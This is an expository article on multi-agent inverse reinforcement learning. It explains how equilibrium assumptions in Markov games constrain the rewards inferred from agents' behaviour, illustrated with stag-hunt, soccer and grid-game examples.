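# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning: inferring agents' rewards in Markov games

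## Markov games and the problem of inferring rewards

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what each of several interacting agents wants from a record of their behaviour. The agents might be drivers on a motorway, animals in an arena or players in a game. A reward represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each situation and combination of the agents' actions, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward and searching for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

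*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behavior to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover its cost function, and to economists who inferred utility functions from decisions in the 1970s. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng brought the problem into machine learning around 2000, for a single agent. Versions with several agents followed from 2010. According to *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025), the first of these assumed a central controller and did not deal with competition.

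The usual reason for inferring a reward, rather than just copying the behaviour, is that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward usually carries over (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Rewards are also hard to write by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even pushing a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward when the robot works from camera images.

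A recent study of mice shows why rewards are hard to infer. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone of an arena to earn anything. With training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow, so both did the same thing on a successful trial. But when the researchers fitted a separate reward to each animal, the leader's depended mostly on where it was in the arena, while the follower's rose steeply as it got closer to its partner. This suggests that the leader wanted to reach a particular place and the follower wanted to be near its partner. The evidence is thin, with only five pairs, and the researchers had decided beforehand that reward could depend only on the two positions and the distance between them, because far too many rewards would have fitted without a restriction of this kind. A mouse may enter a zone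 because it likes the zone, because it likes its partner, or just because it expects its partner to go there.

### Markov games

The standard model for such interactions is the Markov game. It has $n$ agents and a set of states; for the mice, a state would be their two positions. In state $s$, all agents act at once, and their individual actions $a_i$ form a joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. Each agent $i$ then receives the reward $R_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) also includes in its definition a distribution $\nu_0$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning.

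A policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one policy per agent. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The symbols $\pi_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ denote the policies and actions of all agents except $i$.

The state value is

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

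the discounted total that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards if everyone follows $\pi$. The action value is

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\pi}(s'),$$

the same total if the agents play $a$ now and return to $\pi$ afterwards. But agent $i$ controls only its own part of $a$ and moves without seeing the rest. What bears on its choice is the average

$$\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

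the worth of an action of its own, given how the others tend to act. Zhang and colleagues average over what agent $i$ believes the others will do, which need not be what they actually do.

Suppose now that the other agents' policies stay fixed. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary one-agent problem, its induced decision problem, with transitions and rewards

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

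With their policies fixed, the other agents become part of agent $i$'s environment. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives the transition formula for two players. Much of the theory of inferring rewards in games relies on this reduction to a single-agent problem, so it shares the reduction's weakness that agent $i$ faces a different problem if the others change their policies.

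### Equilibrium and the Nash gap

A policy that is optimal in agent $i$'s induced decision problem is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. If every agent plays a best response to the rest, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium:

$$V_i^{\pi}(\nu_0)\;\ge\;V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(\nu_0)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i',$$

where $V_i(\nu_0)$ averages the state value over starting states. No agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Freihaut and Ramponi ask for more, that the inequality hold from every state. The two definitions agree whenever the game can start in any state.

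The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from this condition:

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)=\max_i\,\max_{\pi_i'}\Big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(\nu_0)-V_i^{\pi}(\nu_0)\Big].$$

The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating while the others keep their policies fixed, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some papers add up the agents' gains instead of taking the largest, which changes the size of the gap but not where it is zero. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, object that such measures ignore how the other agents will react to a change of policy.

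Nash equilibrium makes the agents randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium lets them share a signal, such as a traffic light. Let $\sigma(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the signal suggests joint action $a$, with each agent seeing only its own part. The condition is

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\,\big[Q_i^{\sigma}(s,a_i,a_{-i})-Q_i^{\sigma}(s,a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0$$

for every agent, state, suggestion $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$. An agent that receives the suggestion $a_i$ cannot do better, on average, by playing something else.

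### Inverse reinforcement learning with one agent

With one agent, the task is to find a reward that explains a record of behaviour, given a Markov decision process whose reward is missing. Arora and Doshi illustrate this with a car merging onto a congested freeway. The merging car treats the driver already in the lane as following an optimal policy for an unknown reward, and tries to learn that driver's preferences.

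Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what optimality implies. Take the case in which reward depends only on the state, so that $R$ is a list with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere. The values satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The observed policy is optimal if and only if no other action leads, on average, to a better next state, that is, if $P_\pi V\ge P_a V$ in every state. Putting the two together,

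$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in the unknown $R$, so a computer can handle them easily. But $R=0$ satisfies all of them, whatever the behaviour, because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero.

Two states are enough to show how much else gets through. An agent can be in X or Y, and in either it can stay or move to the other. An observer sees it move from X to Y and then remain in Y. With $\gamma=0.5$ the inequalities boil down to $R(Y)\ge R(X)$. Paying 0 in X and 1 in Y fits, and so does paying 5 in both. If reward may depend on the action as well, the condition becomes that the observed action has the highest action value in each state, and all of these pass:

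| Reward | Stay in X | Move X to Y | Stay in Y | Move Y to X | Value of X, Y | Lead of observed action in X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Add 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11, 12 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3, 6 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Potential shaping | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Penalty for leaving Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | −40 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 41.5 |

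Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are familiar from utility theory. Potential shaping is less obvious. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. The table uses $\Phi(X)=0$ and $\Phi(Y)=4$. The agent then looks as if it dislikes Y, since it receives a negative reward for every step there, but it still goes to Y and stays because the reward of 2 for moving there makes up for the later losses.

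Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every Markov decision process, and that any other transformation except scaling can change it in some process. In a single fixed process, even more transformations preserve the optimal policy, so the reward is more ambiguous. In the last row, a penalty of 40 for leaving Y doesn't change the optimal policy, but no combination of constants, scaling and shaping produces this penalty, because those either leave both leads unchanged or multiply them by the same factor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

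The observer therefore has to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested picking the one that separates the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible, which a linear programme can find once the rewards have bounds. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, this puts X at −1 and Y at 1. Those values are a convention, since the behaviour supports 0 and 0.1 equally well. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) still face this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, which removes scaling and the all-zero reward, but a constant reward still meets these constraints, and they warn that a solver may return it.

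Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, selects an answer by changing the assumption about the agent. It no longer has to be optimal, only more likely to do things that pay more. In the form that Cao and colleagues write down, a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions has probability

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau)\;\propto\;\nu_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

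so that, chance in the environment aside, each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The observer usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features (for a driver, say, speed and distance to the next car) and looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. At each step of the search, a weight goes up if the data contain more of its feature than the model predicts and down if they contain less. The search stops when the totals match.

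A close relative of this model puts the randomness into each choice. An agent with precision $\eta$ plays

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(\eta\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]\big),$$

where both values now include a bonus for keeping choices random. High precision brings back the optimal agent; at precision zero every action is equally likely. This makes behaviour far more informative, because frequencies now reflect how much better one action is than another. If the same actions are available everywhere, a reward of zero predicts an even spread of choices and explains nothing else. The penalty of 40 in the table would show up too, as an agent that almost never leaves Y.

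Constants and shaping survive even so. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$R(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and that no other rewards do. A count makes this plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one value $v(s)$ per state. Scale is recoverable only if the observer knows $\eta$, since tripling the reward and cutting the precision to a third gives the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues also show a way out: watching the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, pins the reward down to an added constant.

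### What changes with several agents

The simplest example that shows the new difficulties is a stag hunt. Two hunters choose at the same moment between Stag and Hare, once. Freihaut and Ramponi use these payoffs, with hunter 1's first:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, catching a hare takes two hunters, whereas in the usual story a hunter can catch one alone. The game is a Markov game with a single state and no future, so values are expected payoffs and potential shaping only adds a constant.

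If both play Stag, a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0, so Stag-Stag is a Nash equilibrium. Hare-Hare is another, since a hunter who switches drops from 1 to 0. To find the third, let $q$ be the probability that the partner plays Stag. Stag then yields $3q$ on average and Hare yields $1-q$, and the two are equal at $q=1/4$. If both hunters play Stag a quarter of the time, neither can gain by changing, and each averages 0.75. This equilibrium is odd for an observer because hunter 1's frequency is set by the requirement that hunter 2 be indifferent, so it depends on hunter 2's payoffs and not on hunter 1's. A shared coin toss that sends both hunters to Stag or both to Hare is a correlated equilibrium in which each averages 2.

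So one game has equilibria worth 3, 2, 1 and 0.75 to each hunter, whereas a single agent's optimal policies all have the same value. This difference is the reason for judging policies by the Nash gap instead of the value gap, which researchers carried over from single-agent work. The value gap is the most that any agent loses relative to the demonstrators' policy. Suppose the demonstrators played Hare-Hare and a learner produces a joint policy in which each hunter plays Stag 80% of the time. Each hunter earns 1.96, almost twice what the demonstrators got, so the value gap shows no loss. Yet either hunter could earn 2.4 by always playing Stag, so the Nash gap is 0.44. Conversely, if the demonstrators played Stag-Stag and the learner plays Hare-Hare, the value gap is 2 and the Nash gap is zero.

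Another difficulty is that an agent's behaviour contains too little information to determine its reward. The reward depends on the actions of all agents, but the policy gives probabilities only for the agent's own actions. With two agents and ten actions each, agent 1 has 100 rewards per state, while its policy has only nine independent probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi show that even when the agents choose noisily, the single-agent theory recovers at most an average reward for each of agent 1's own actions, weighted by how often agent 2 plays each of its actions. That average is the reward of the induced decision problem. If hunter 2 always plays Stag, hunter 1's payoff for Hare-Hare has no weight in the average, which is therefore the same whether that payoff is 1 or −1. If hunter 2 then switches to Hare, hunter 1 should also switch if the payoff is 1, but should stay with Stag and receive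 0 if it is −1.

Finally, the inferred rewards depend on what the observer assumes about how the agents choose. Suppose that, in a long record, both hunters play Stag a quarter of the time, independently. The observer knows that the payoffs are symmetric, that mismatched choices give zero and that Stag-Stag gives 3. If the hunters are at a Nash equilibrium, they must be indifferent between Stag and Hare, so Hare-Hare gives 1. If they instead choose noisily with precision 1, each correctly expecting the other to do the same (a quantal response equilibrium), they play Hare three times as often as Stag because its expected payoff is higher by $\log 3$, about 1.10. Solving $0.75\,x-0.25\times 3=1.10$ gives a Hare-Hare payoff $x$ of about 2.46.

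## How an assumed solution concept becomes constraints on rewards

The hunters' inferred payoffs differed under Nash equilibrium and noisy choice because the two assumptions constrain the rewards differently. For the equilibrium concepts, the constraints are inequalities linear in the unknown rewards, like those Ng and Russell found for a single agent.

### From a joint policy to inequalities

Suppose an observer knows the joint policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities, and asks which rewards would make $\pi$ a Nash equilibrium. Write $R_i$ as one long list, with an entry for each state and joint action. The observer begins by expressing values in terms of rewards. Let $B_\pi$ be the matrix that averages such a list over the joint actions in $\pi$, so that $(B_\pi R_i)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)R_i(s,a)$, and let $P$ hold the transition probabilities from each state and joint action. Then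 $P_\pi=B_\pi P$ describes how the state moves when everyone follows $\pi$, and

$$V_i=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi R_i,\qquad Q_i=R_i+\gamma P V_i=D_\pi R_i,\qquad D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi .$$

The observer knows every entry of the matrix $D_\pi$, so the inverse problem is easier than finding an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium requires varying $\pi$, which changes $D_\pi$ in a complicated way.

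The next step is to write down the possible deviations. Let $B_{a_i,\pi_{-i}}$ average over the other agents' policies while agent $i$ plays $a_i$ in every state. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium from every state if and only if

$$(B_{a_i,\pi_{-i}}-B_\pi)\,D_\pi R_i\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i .$$

In words, no action of agent $i$ has an average value $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ above the state value $V_i^\pi(s)$. This condition also rules out gains from changing the agent's whole policy, as a Nash equilibrium requires, because in the induced decision problem a policy that no one-step change can improve is already optimal.

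The state value is the average of $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ over the actions that agent $i$ plays. If one of those actions were worth less than the average, another would have to be worth more, which the inequality forbids. So every action that the agent plays with positive probability must tie for best, and the inequality becomes an equation for those actions. An observer therefore learns more from an agent that randomises than from one that always plays the same action, provided the agent is at equilibrium.

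In a general-sum game, where the agents' rewards need not be related, $R_1$ appears only in agent 1's inequalities. A two-player zero-sum game ties the rewards together, because $R_2=-R_1$. Writing $R$ for $R_1$, the conditions become

$$(B_{a_1,\pi_2}-B_\pi)\,D_\pi R\le 0,\qquad (B_{\pi_1,a_2}-B_\pi)\,D_\pi R\ge 0 ,$$

so that both players' behaviour bears on the same list of numbers. Policies that meet these conditions are minimax policies: each player secures the best total it can guarantee against any opponent.

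For a correlated equilibrium with signal $\sigma$, the observer puts $Q_i=D_\sigma R_i$ into the condition from the previous section:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[(D_\sigma R_i)(s,a_i,a_{-i})-(D_\sigma R_i)(s,a_i',a_{-i})\Big]\ge 0 .$$

If the agents randomise independently, $\sigma$ is the product of their individual strategies, so agent $i$'s own probability cancels and the correlated equilibrium condition reduces to the Nash condition. Nash and correlated equilibrium therefore impose different constraints on rewards only when the agents' actions are correlated.

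### The stag hunt under six assumptions

In the earlier stag hunt, now with unknown payoffs, $R_1(SH)$ is hunter 1's payoff when hunter 1 plays Stag and hunter 2 plays Hare. The observer sees both hunters play Stag every time. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) adds three solution concepts to the usual ones. In an adversarial equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating and no agent is worse off if the other deviates. In a coordination equilibrium, every agent gets the most the game can give it. Cooperative agents maximise the sum of their rewards, even if one of them loses as a result.

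| Assumption | What it implies if both always play Stag |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | $R_1(SS)\ge R_1(HS)$ and $R_2(SS)\ge R_2(SH)$ |
| Correlated equilibrium | The same |
| Zero-sum minimax | $R_1(HS)\le R_1(SS)\le R_1(SH)$ |
| Adversarial equilibrium | The Nash conditions, and $R_1(SS)\le R_1(SH)$, $R_2(SS)\le R_2(HS)$ |
| Coordination equilibrium | $R_1(SS)$ is at least $R_1$ of every other outcome; likewise for $R_2$ |
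| Cooperative play | $R_1(SS)+R_2(SS)$ is at least the sum at every other outcome |

The payoffs used earlier (3 each for Stag-Stag, 1 each for Hare-Hare, nothing for a mismatch) satisfy the Nash, correlated, coordination and cooperative conditions. They violate the adversarial conditions because hunter 1's payoff drops from 3 to 0 if the partner switches to Hare, so an observer who assumed the hunters were adversaries would rule out the true rewards.

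If the hunters follow the shared coin toss instead, assuming a Nash equilibrium can give different constraints from assuming a correlated equilibrium. A hunter whose signal is Stag knows that the partner is playing Stag too, and likewise for Hare. An observer who assumes a correlated equilibrium therefore infers $R_1(SS)\ge R_1(HS)$ and $R_1(HH)\ge R_1(SH)$ for hunter 1. A second observer, who assumes a Nash equilibrium and records only that each hunter plays Stag half the time, infers that the hunters are indifferent, which gives $R_1(SS)+R_1(SH)=R_1(HS)+R_1(HH)$. If the reward for a mismatch is zero, the first observer concludes that the rewards for Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare are both at least zero, and the second concludes that they are equal. The true rewards of 3 and 1 fit only the first conclusion. The second observer could have avoided the mistake by looking at the joint record, where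 the hunters never mismatch.

### Zero-sum games and the weight of the prior

Natarajan and colleagues (2010) introduced the earliest method, which uses a central controller. Reddy and colleagues (2012) instead assumed a Nash equilibrium and inferred the agents' rewards one at a time, which is why their method is called decentralised. As Lin, Adams and Beling present it, a linear programme finds the reward that maximises the observed policy's advantage over the best alternative action, minus a penalty on large rewards. This extends Ng and Russell's idea to games. The method gets less information about the reward from states where the agent randomises, because the actions the agent plays there must have equal expected value.

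Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, choose among the surviving rewards with a prior. Before looking at the behaviour, the observer describes its guess about $R$ as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The behaviour then has probability one under any reward that makes it minimax and zero under all others. The most probable reward solves

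$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac12\,(R-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(R-\mu)\quad\text{subject to the zero-sum inequalities,}$$

a convex problem that standard software can handle. The answer is the feasible reward closest to the guess $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ determines which departures from the guess count as large. If $\mu$ already satisfies the inequalities, the answer is just $\mu$. In particular, a guess of zero everywhere comes back as zero, whatever the players did. The derivation assumes that each reward under consideration has a single minimax joint policy, and the zero reward breaks this assumption.

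They tested the method on a simplified game of soccer. Two players move on a grid of 20 squares, and the one with the ball can also shoot, with a chance of scoring that depends on its position. If both land on the same square, the ball may change hands. The game has 800 states. With six actions for the player holding the ball and five for the other, $R$ has 24,000 entries, constrained by 8,800 inequalities. The observer receives the complete minimax policies and the dynamics, and must infer where the goals are and how well each player shoots.

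The researchers compared three prior means and two covariances. The weak mean assigns a reward to a player just for having the ball, the medium one encodes a guess that a goal lies somewhere along the correct edge, and the strong one puts the goals in the right squares but contains no information about the players' shooting skills. One covariance treats all the rewards as independent. The other encodes the game's structure, in which the reward for a shot depends only on the shooter's position and every other reward depends only on the state. As a further test, a new player used the inferred rewards to plan a policy and played 10,000 rounds against one of the original players, with the ball changing hands less often than in the observed game.

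| Prior mean | Error, independent rewards | Wins | Error, structured rewards | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.454 | 0% | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Medium | 0.217 | 37.6% | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Strong | 0.206 | 37.6% | 0.026 | 49.2% |

The error is the root-mean-square error in the chance of scoring from each square, and the win rates leave out undecided rounds. A player who knew the true rewards won 49.95% and one who moved at random won 22.8%, so using the rewards inferred with the weakest prior was worse than moving at random. Knowing what the reward can depend on helped far more than knowing where the goals are, since the weak mean with the right structure easily beat the strong mean without it. This favors observers who already know a lot about the game, but it also means that the equilibrium inequalities contributed only a small part of the improvement.

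Behaviour may not reveal everything the observer wants to know. When players rarely lose the ball in a collision, they prefer to dribble it to the goal. If they lose it in 20% of collisions, they still get through with probability of at least $0.8^4\approx0.41$, so they never shoot from squares where the chance of scoring is 0.1 or 0.3. The inequalities then give an upper bound on the value of these shots but cannot distinguish a poor shot from a hopeless one. In the researchers' tests, the estimates of shooting skill got worse as the probability of losing the ball in a collision fell.

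The set-up makes other strong assumptions. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) assumes that each player knows the other's rewards perfectly and that the observer knows both policies. Lin, Beling and Cogill acknowledge that an observer is more likely to see actions than policies. One observed action per state reveals the policy of a single optimal agent that never randomises, but a finite record of actions gives only estimates of the probabilities in a mixed policy.

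### Choosing a reward in general-sum games

General-sum games usually have several equilibria with different values, so it's no longer obvious how probable the observed one is under a given reward. Lin, Beling and Cogill already noted that one could assume that players pick an equilibrium at random or tend towards the more valuable ones, and that this choice would affect the inferred rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling make the choice part of the problem by defining a separate inference problem for each of five kinds of play: cooperative, adversarial, coordination, and the Nash and correlated equilibria with the highest total value (which they call utilitarian).

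For cooperative, adversarial and coordination play they keep the Gaussian prior and replace only the inequalities. The cooperative condition is

$$(B_\pi-B_a)\,D_\pi\,(R_1+R_2)\ge 0\qquad\text{for every joint action } a,$$

where $B_a$ corresponds to playing $a$ in every state. Only the sum of the rewards appears. The paper's own example of cooperation is a basketball team that plays for total points instead of anyone's personal score. An observer could learn something about how much such a team values an outcome, but how that value divides among the players comes entirely from the prior.

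They justify the method by arguing that each of these equilibria is unique if it exists, but this claim is too strong. If Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare each gave both players 3 and mismatches gave them nothing, both would be coordination equilibria, although with the same value. The inequalities allow such ties and the zero reward.

For the two utilitarian problems, no known linear condition guarantees that the observed equilibrium is the best one, so the method only favours rewards that make this likely. Let $V=V_1+V_2$ be the total value of the observed policy, and let $y(s)$ be an upper bound on what the agents could obtain together by cooperating for one step and then going back to $\pi$. The programme is

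$$\text{maximise}\quad\sum_s\Big[V(s)-\lambda\big(y(s)-V(s)\big)\Big]-\beta\big(\lVert R_1\rVert_1+\lVert R_2\rVert_1\big)$$

subject to $y(s)\ge V(s)$, to $y(s)\ge Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)$ for every joint action, and to the Nash or correlated inequalities. The term with $\lambda$ penalises rewards under which the agents are leaving a lot on the table. On its own it would pick the zero reward, where there is nothing to leave, so the objective also includes the total value. The last term prefers rewards with few non-zero entries. Every part of the objective grows in proportion to the rewards, so the programme returns either zero or infinitely large rewards unless the observer also limits their size.

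The tests used two small grid games in which two agents walk home and receive 1 on arrival. In one game the homes are separate; in the other they coincide, and barriers block some moves half the time. For coordination play, the agents got their reward only if they arrived together. The researchers computed a joint policy of each kind except the adversarial one, and gave it to three methods: their own for that kind of play, Reddy and colleagues' Nash method, and a single-agent method that treats the other agent as part of the environment. These are the errors in the first game, after rescaling the inferred rewards to run from 0 to 1:

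| How the agents played | Method for that concept | Decentralised Nash method | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Best Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

At least part of the decentralised method's disadvantage in the table must come from how it picks a reward, rather than from assuming the wrong solution concept. In the last row, the agents play a Nash equilibrium and the method assumes one, yet its error is as high as anywhere else in the column. Lin, Adams and Beling attribute the near-perfect scores in the first column to noiseless moves, to policies that were exactly the equilibria of interest, and to strong prior information with tuned coefficients.

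The single-agent method does badly in three of the four rows, though it might do better with more agents. The paper compares financial markets with many traders to markets dominated by a few, as cryptocurrency was at the time. Individual moves tend to cancel out when there are many traders, so each can reasonably treat the others as a random environment. In a market dominated by a few, each trader has to think about what the others will do.

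A further experiment shows how sensitive the result is to the observed policy. In the first grid game, which has 72 states, the researchers replaced the best-Nash policy with uniformly random play in some randomly chosen states, as an observer with missing data might. Doing this in one state raised the error from 0 to 0.052, and doing it in ten raised it to 0.116.

The adversarial method was tested separately, in a version of the soccer game. The game was zero-sum, but the observer assumed only that the players were adversaries. With the strongest prior, a player using the inferred rewards won 25.3% of games against one that knew the true rewards and lost 24.8%, with the rest drawn. With the weakest prior, the player using inferred rewards never won. Dropping the zero-sum assumption therefore did little harm, but only because a strong prior replaced it.

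### Regret instead of exact equilibrium

All these methods require the observed policy to be an exact equilibrium. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) drop this requirement in *Computational Rationalization*, but only for games in which the players each move once, at the same time. They point out that the observed behaviour may not be optimal under any nontrivial reward, because people make mistakes and the model of their situation is only approximate.

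They assume that an agent's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$ that are the same for everyone. For drivers choosing routes, the features might be travel time, distance and number of junctions. A deviation $f$ is a rule for changing one agent's action, such as "take the side road whenever the signal suggests the motorway". The regret of a joint distribution $\sigma$ is the most that any deviation would gain on average:

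$$\mathrm{Regret}(\sigma\mid w)=\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(f(a)\mid w)-u_i(a\mid w)\big],$$

where $i$ is the agent whose action $f$ changes. If $f$ ranges over all such rules, a regret of zero means a correlated equilibrium. The agents need not reach zero. Waugh and colleagues assume only that they prefer less regret to more.

The observer doesn't know $w$, so the method looks for a predicted behaviour $\hat\sigma$ that has no more regret than the observed behaviour under *every* possible $w$. These infinitely many conditions reduce to a manageable number. For each deviation, the method records the average change in the features as a vector. For example, switching to the side road might save two minutes and add three junctions. The regret condition holds for all $w$ exactly when each of the vectors for $\hat\sigma$ is a weighted average of the vectors for the observed behaviour.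 These constraints are linear in $\hat\sigma$ and the averaging weights, and they define what the paper calls the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

Many predictions usually meet the constraints, so the method takes the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea with reward totals in place of regret, but here the unknown is the behaviour, not the reward. The 2011 version of the paper also claimed to offer a way to recover a reward function, whereas the 2013 abstract mentions only predicting and generalising behaviour. Predicting behaviour is largely enough for forecasting traffic after a road closure, but it leaves open the original question of what the drivers care about.

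### Many players and unknown structure

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 players and two actions each, a single player's payoff table has $2^{20}$ entries, more than a million. If each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, 16 numbers are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, study one-shot games in which each player's payoffs are a known linear function of a short list of parameters $v_i$. These include games on a network of neighbours and congestion games, such as drivers competing for roads.

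The correlated-equilibrium inequalities are linear in $v_i$, but their coefficients are hard to compute without writing out all the joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that this is possible whenever one can efficiently add up the probabilities of all the joint actions that lead to a given outcome, as one can in most of the standard compact games. A linear programme then finds suitable payoffs in polynomial time. Finding payoffs that explain a given Nash equilibrium is therefore easy, although computing one from known payoffs is intractable even with two players.

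The result depends on knowing the game's structure. Suppose instead that the observer has records from $L$ games with the same players and must choose one of $p$ possible networks for each game. There are $p^L$ combinations, and the payoff parameters must fit all the games at once. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that this version is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist.

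Like Kim and colleagues, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to sum to one, and they note that this still allows constant payoffs in games on a network. They suggest choosing the non-negative parameters with the highest entropy. This doesn't work, because entropy is highest when the parameters are all equal, which is the constant solution the rule was meant to avoid. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* selects the incenter of the set of consistent parameters, roughly the point farthest from all the set's boundaries, and argues that this is the most robust choice.

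Instead of listing all the inequalities, an observer can search for violations of them. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown payoff parameters, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\sum_i\Big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(\nu_0;\theta)-V_i^{\pi}(\nu_0;\theta)\Big].$$

One optimiser searches for the most profitable deviations, and the other adjusts the parameters to minimise the gain from them. The minimum is zero exactly when some allowed parameters make $\pi$ a Nash equilibrium. If no parameters do, the procedure still returns those under which the agents had the least to gain by deviating. This suits games with too many actions to list, and adversarial learning from trajectories has a similar structure. But the optimisers must be able to evaluate, for any trial $\theta$, what each agent would earn from behaviour that never occurred, and usually also how those earnings change with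 $\theta$. This requires access to the payoff function, which a log of actions alone doesn't provide. If the allowed parameters include a constant payoff, the minimum is again zero for any $\pi$.

### When the assumed concept is wrong

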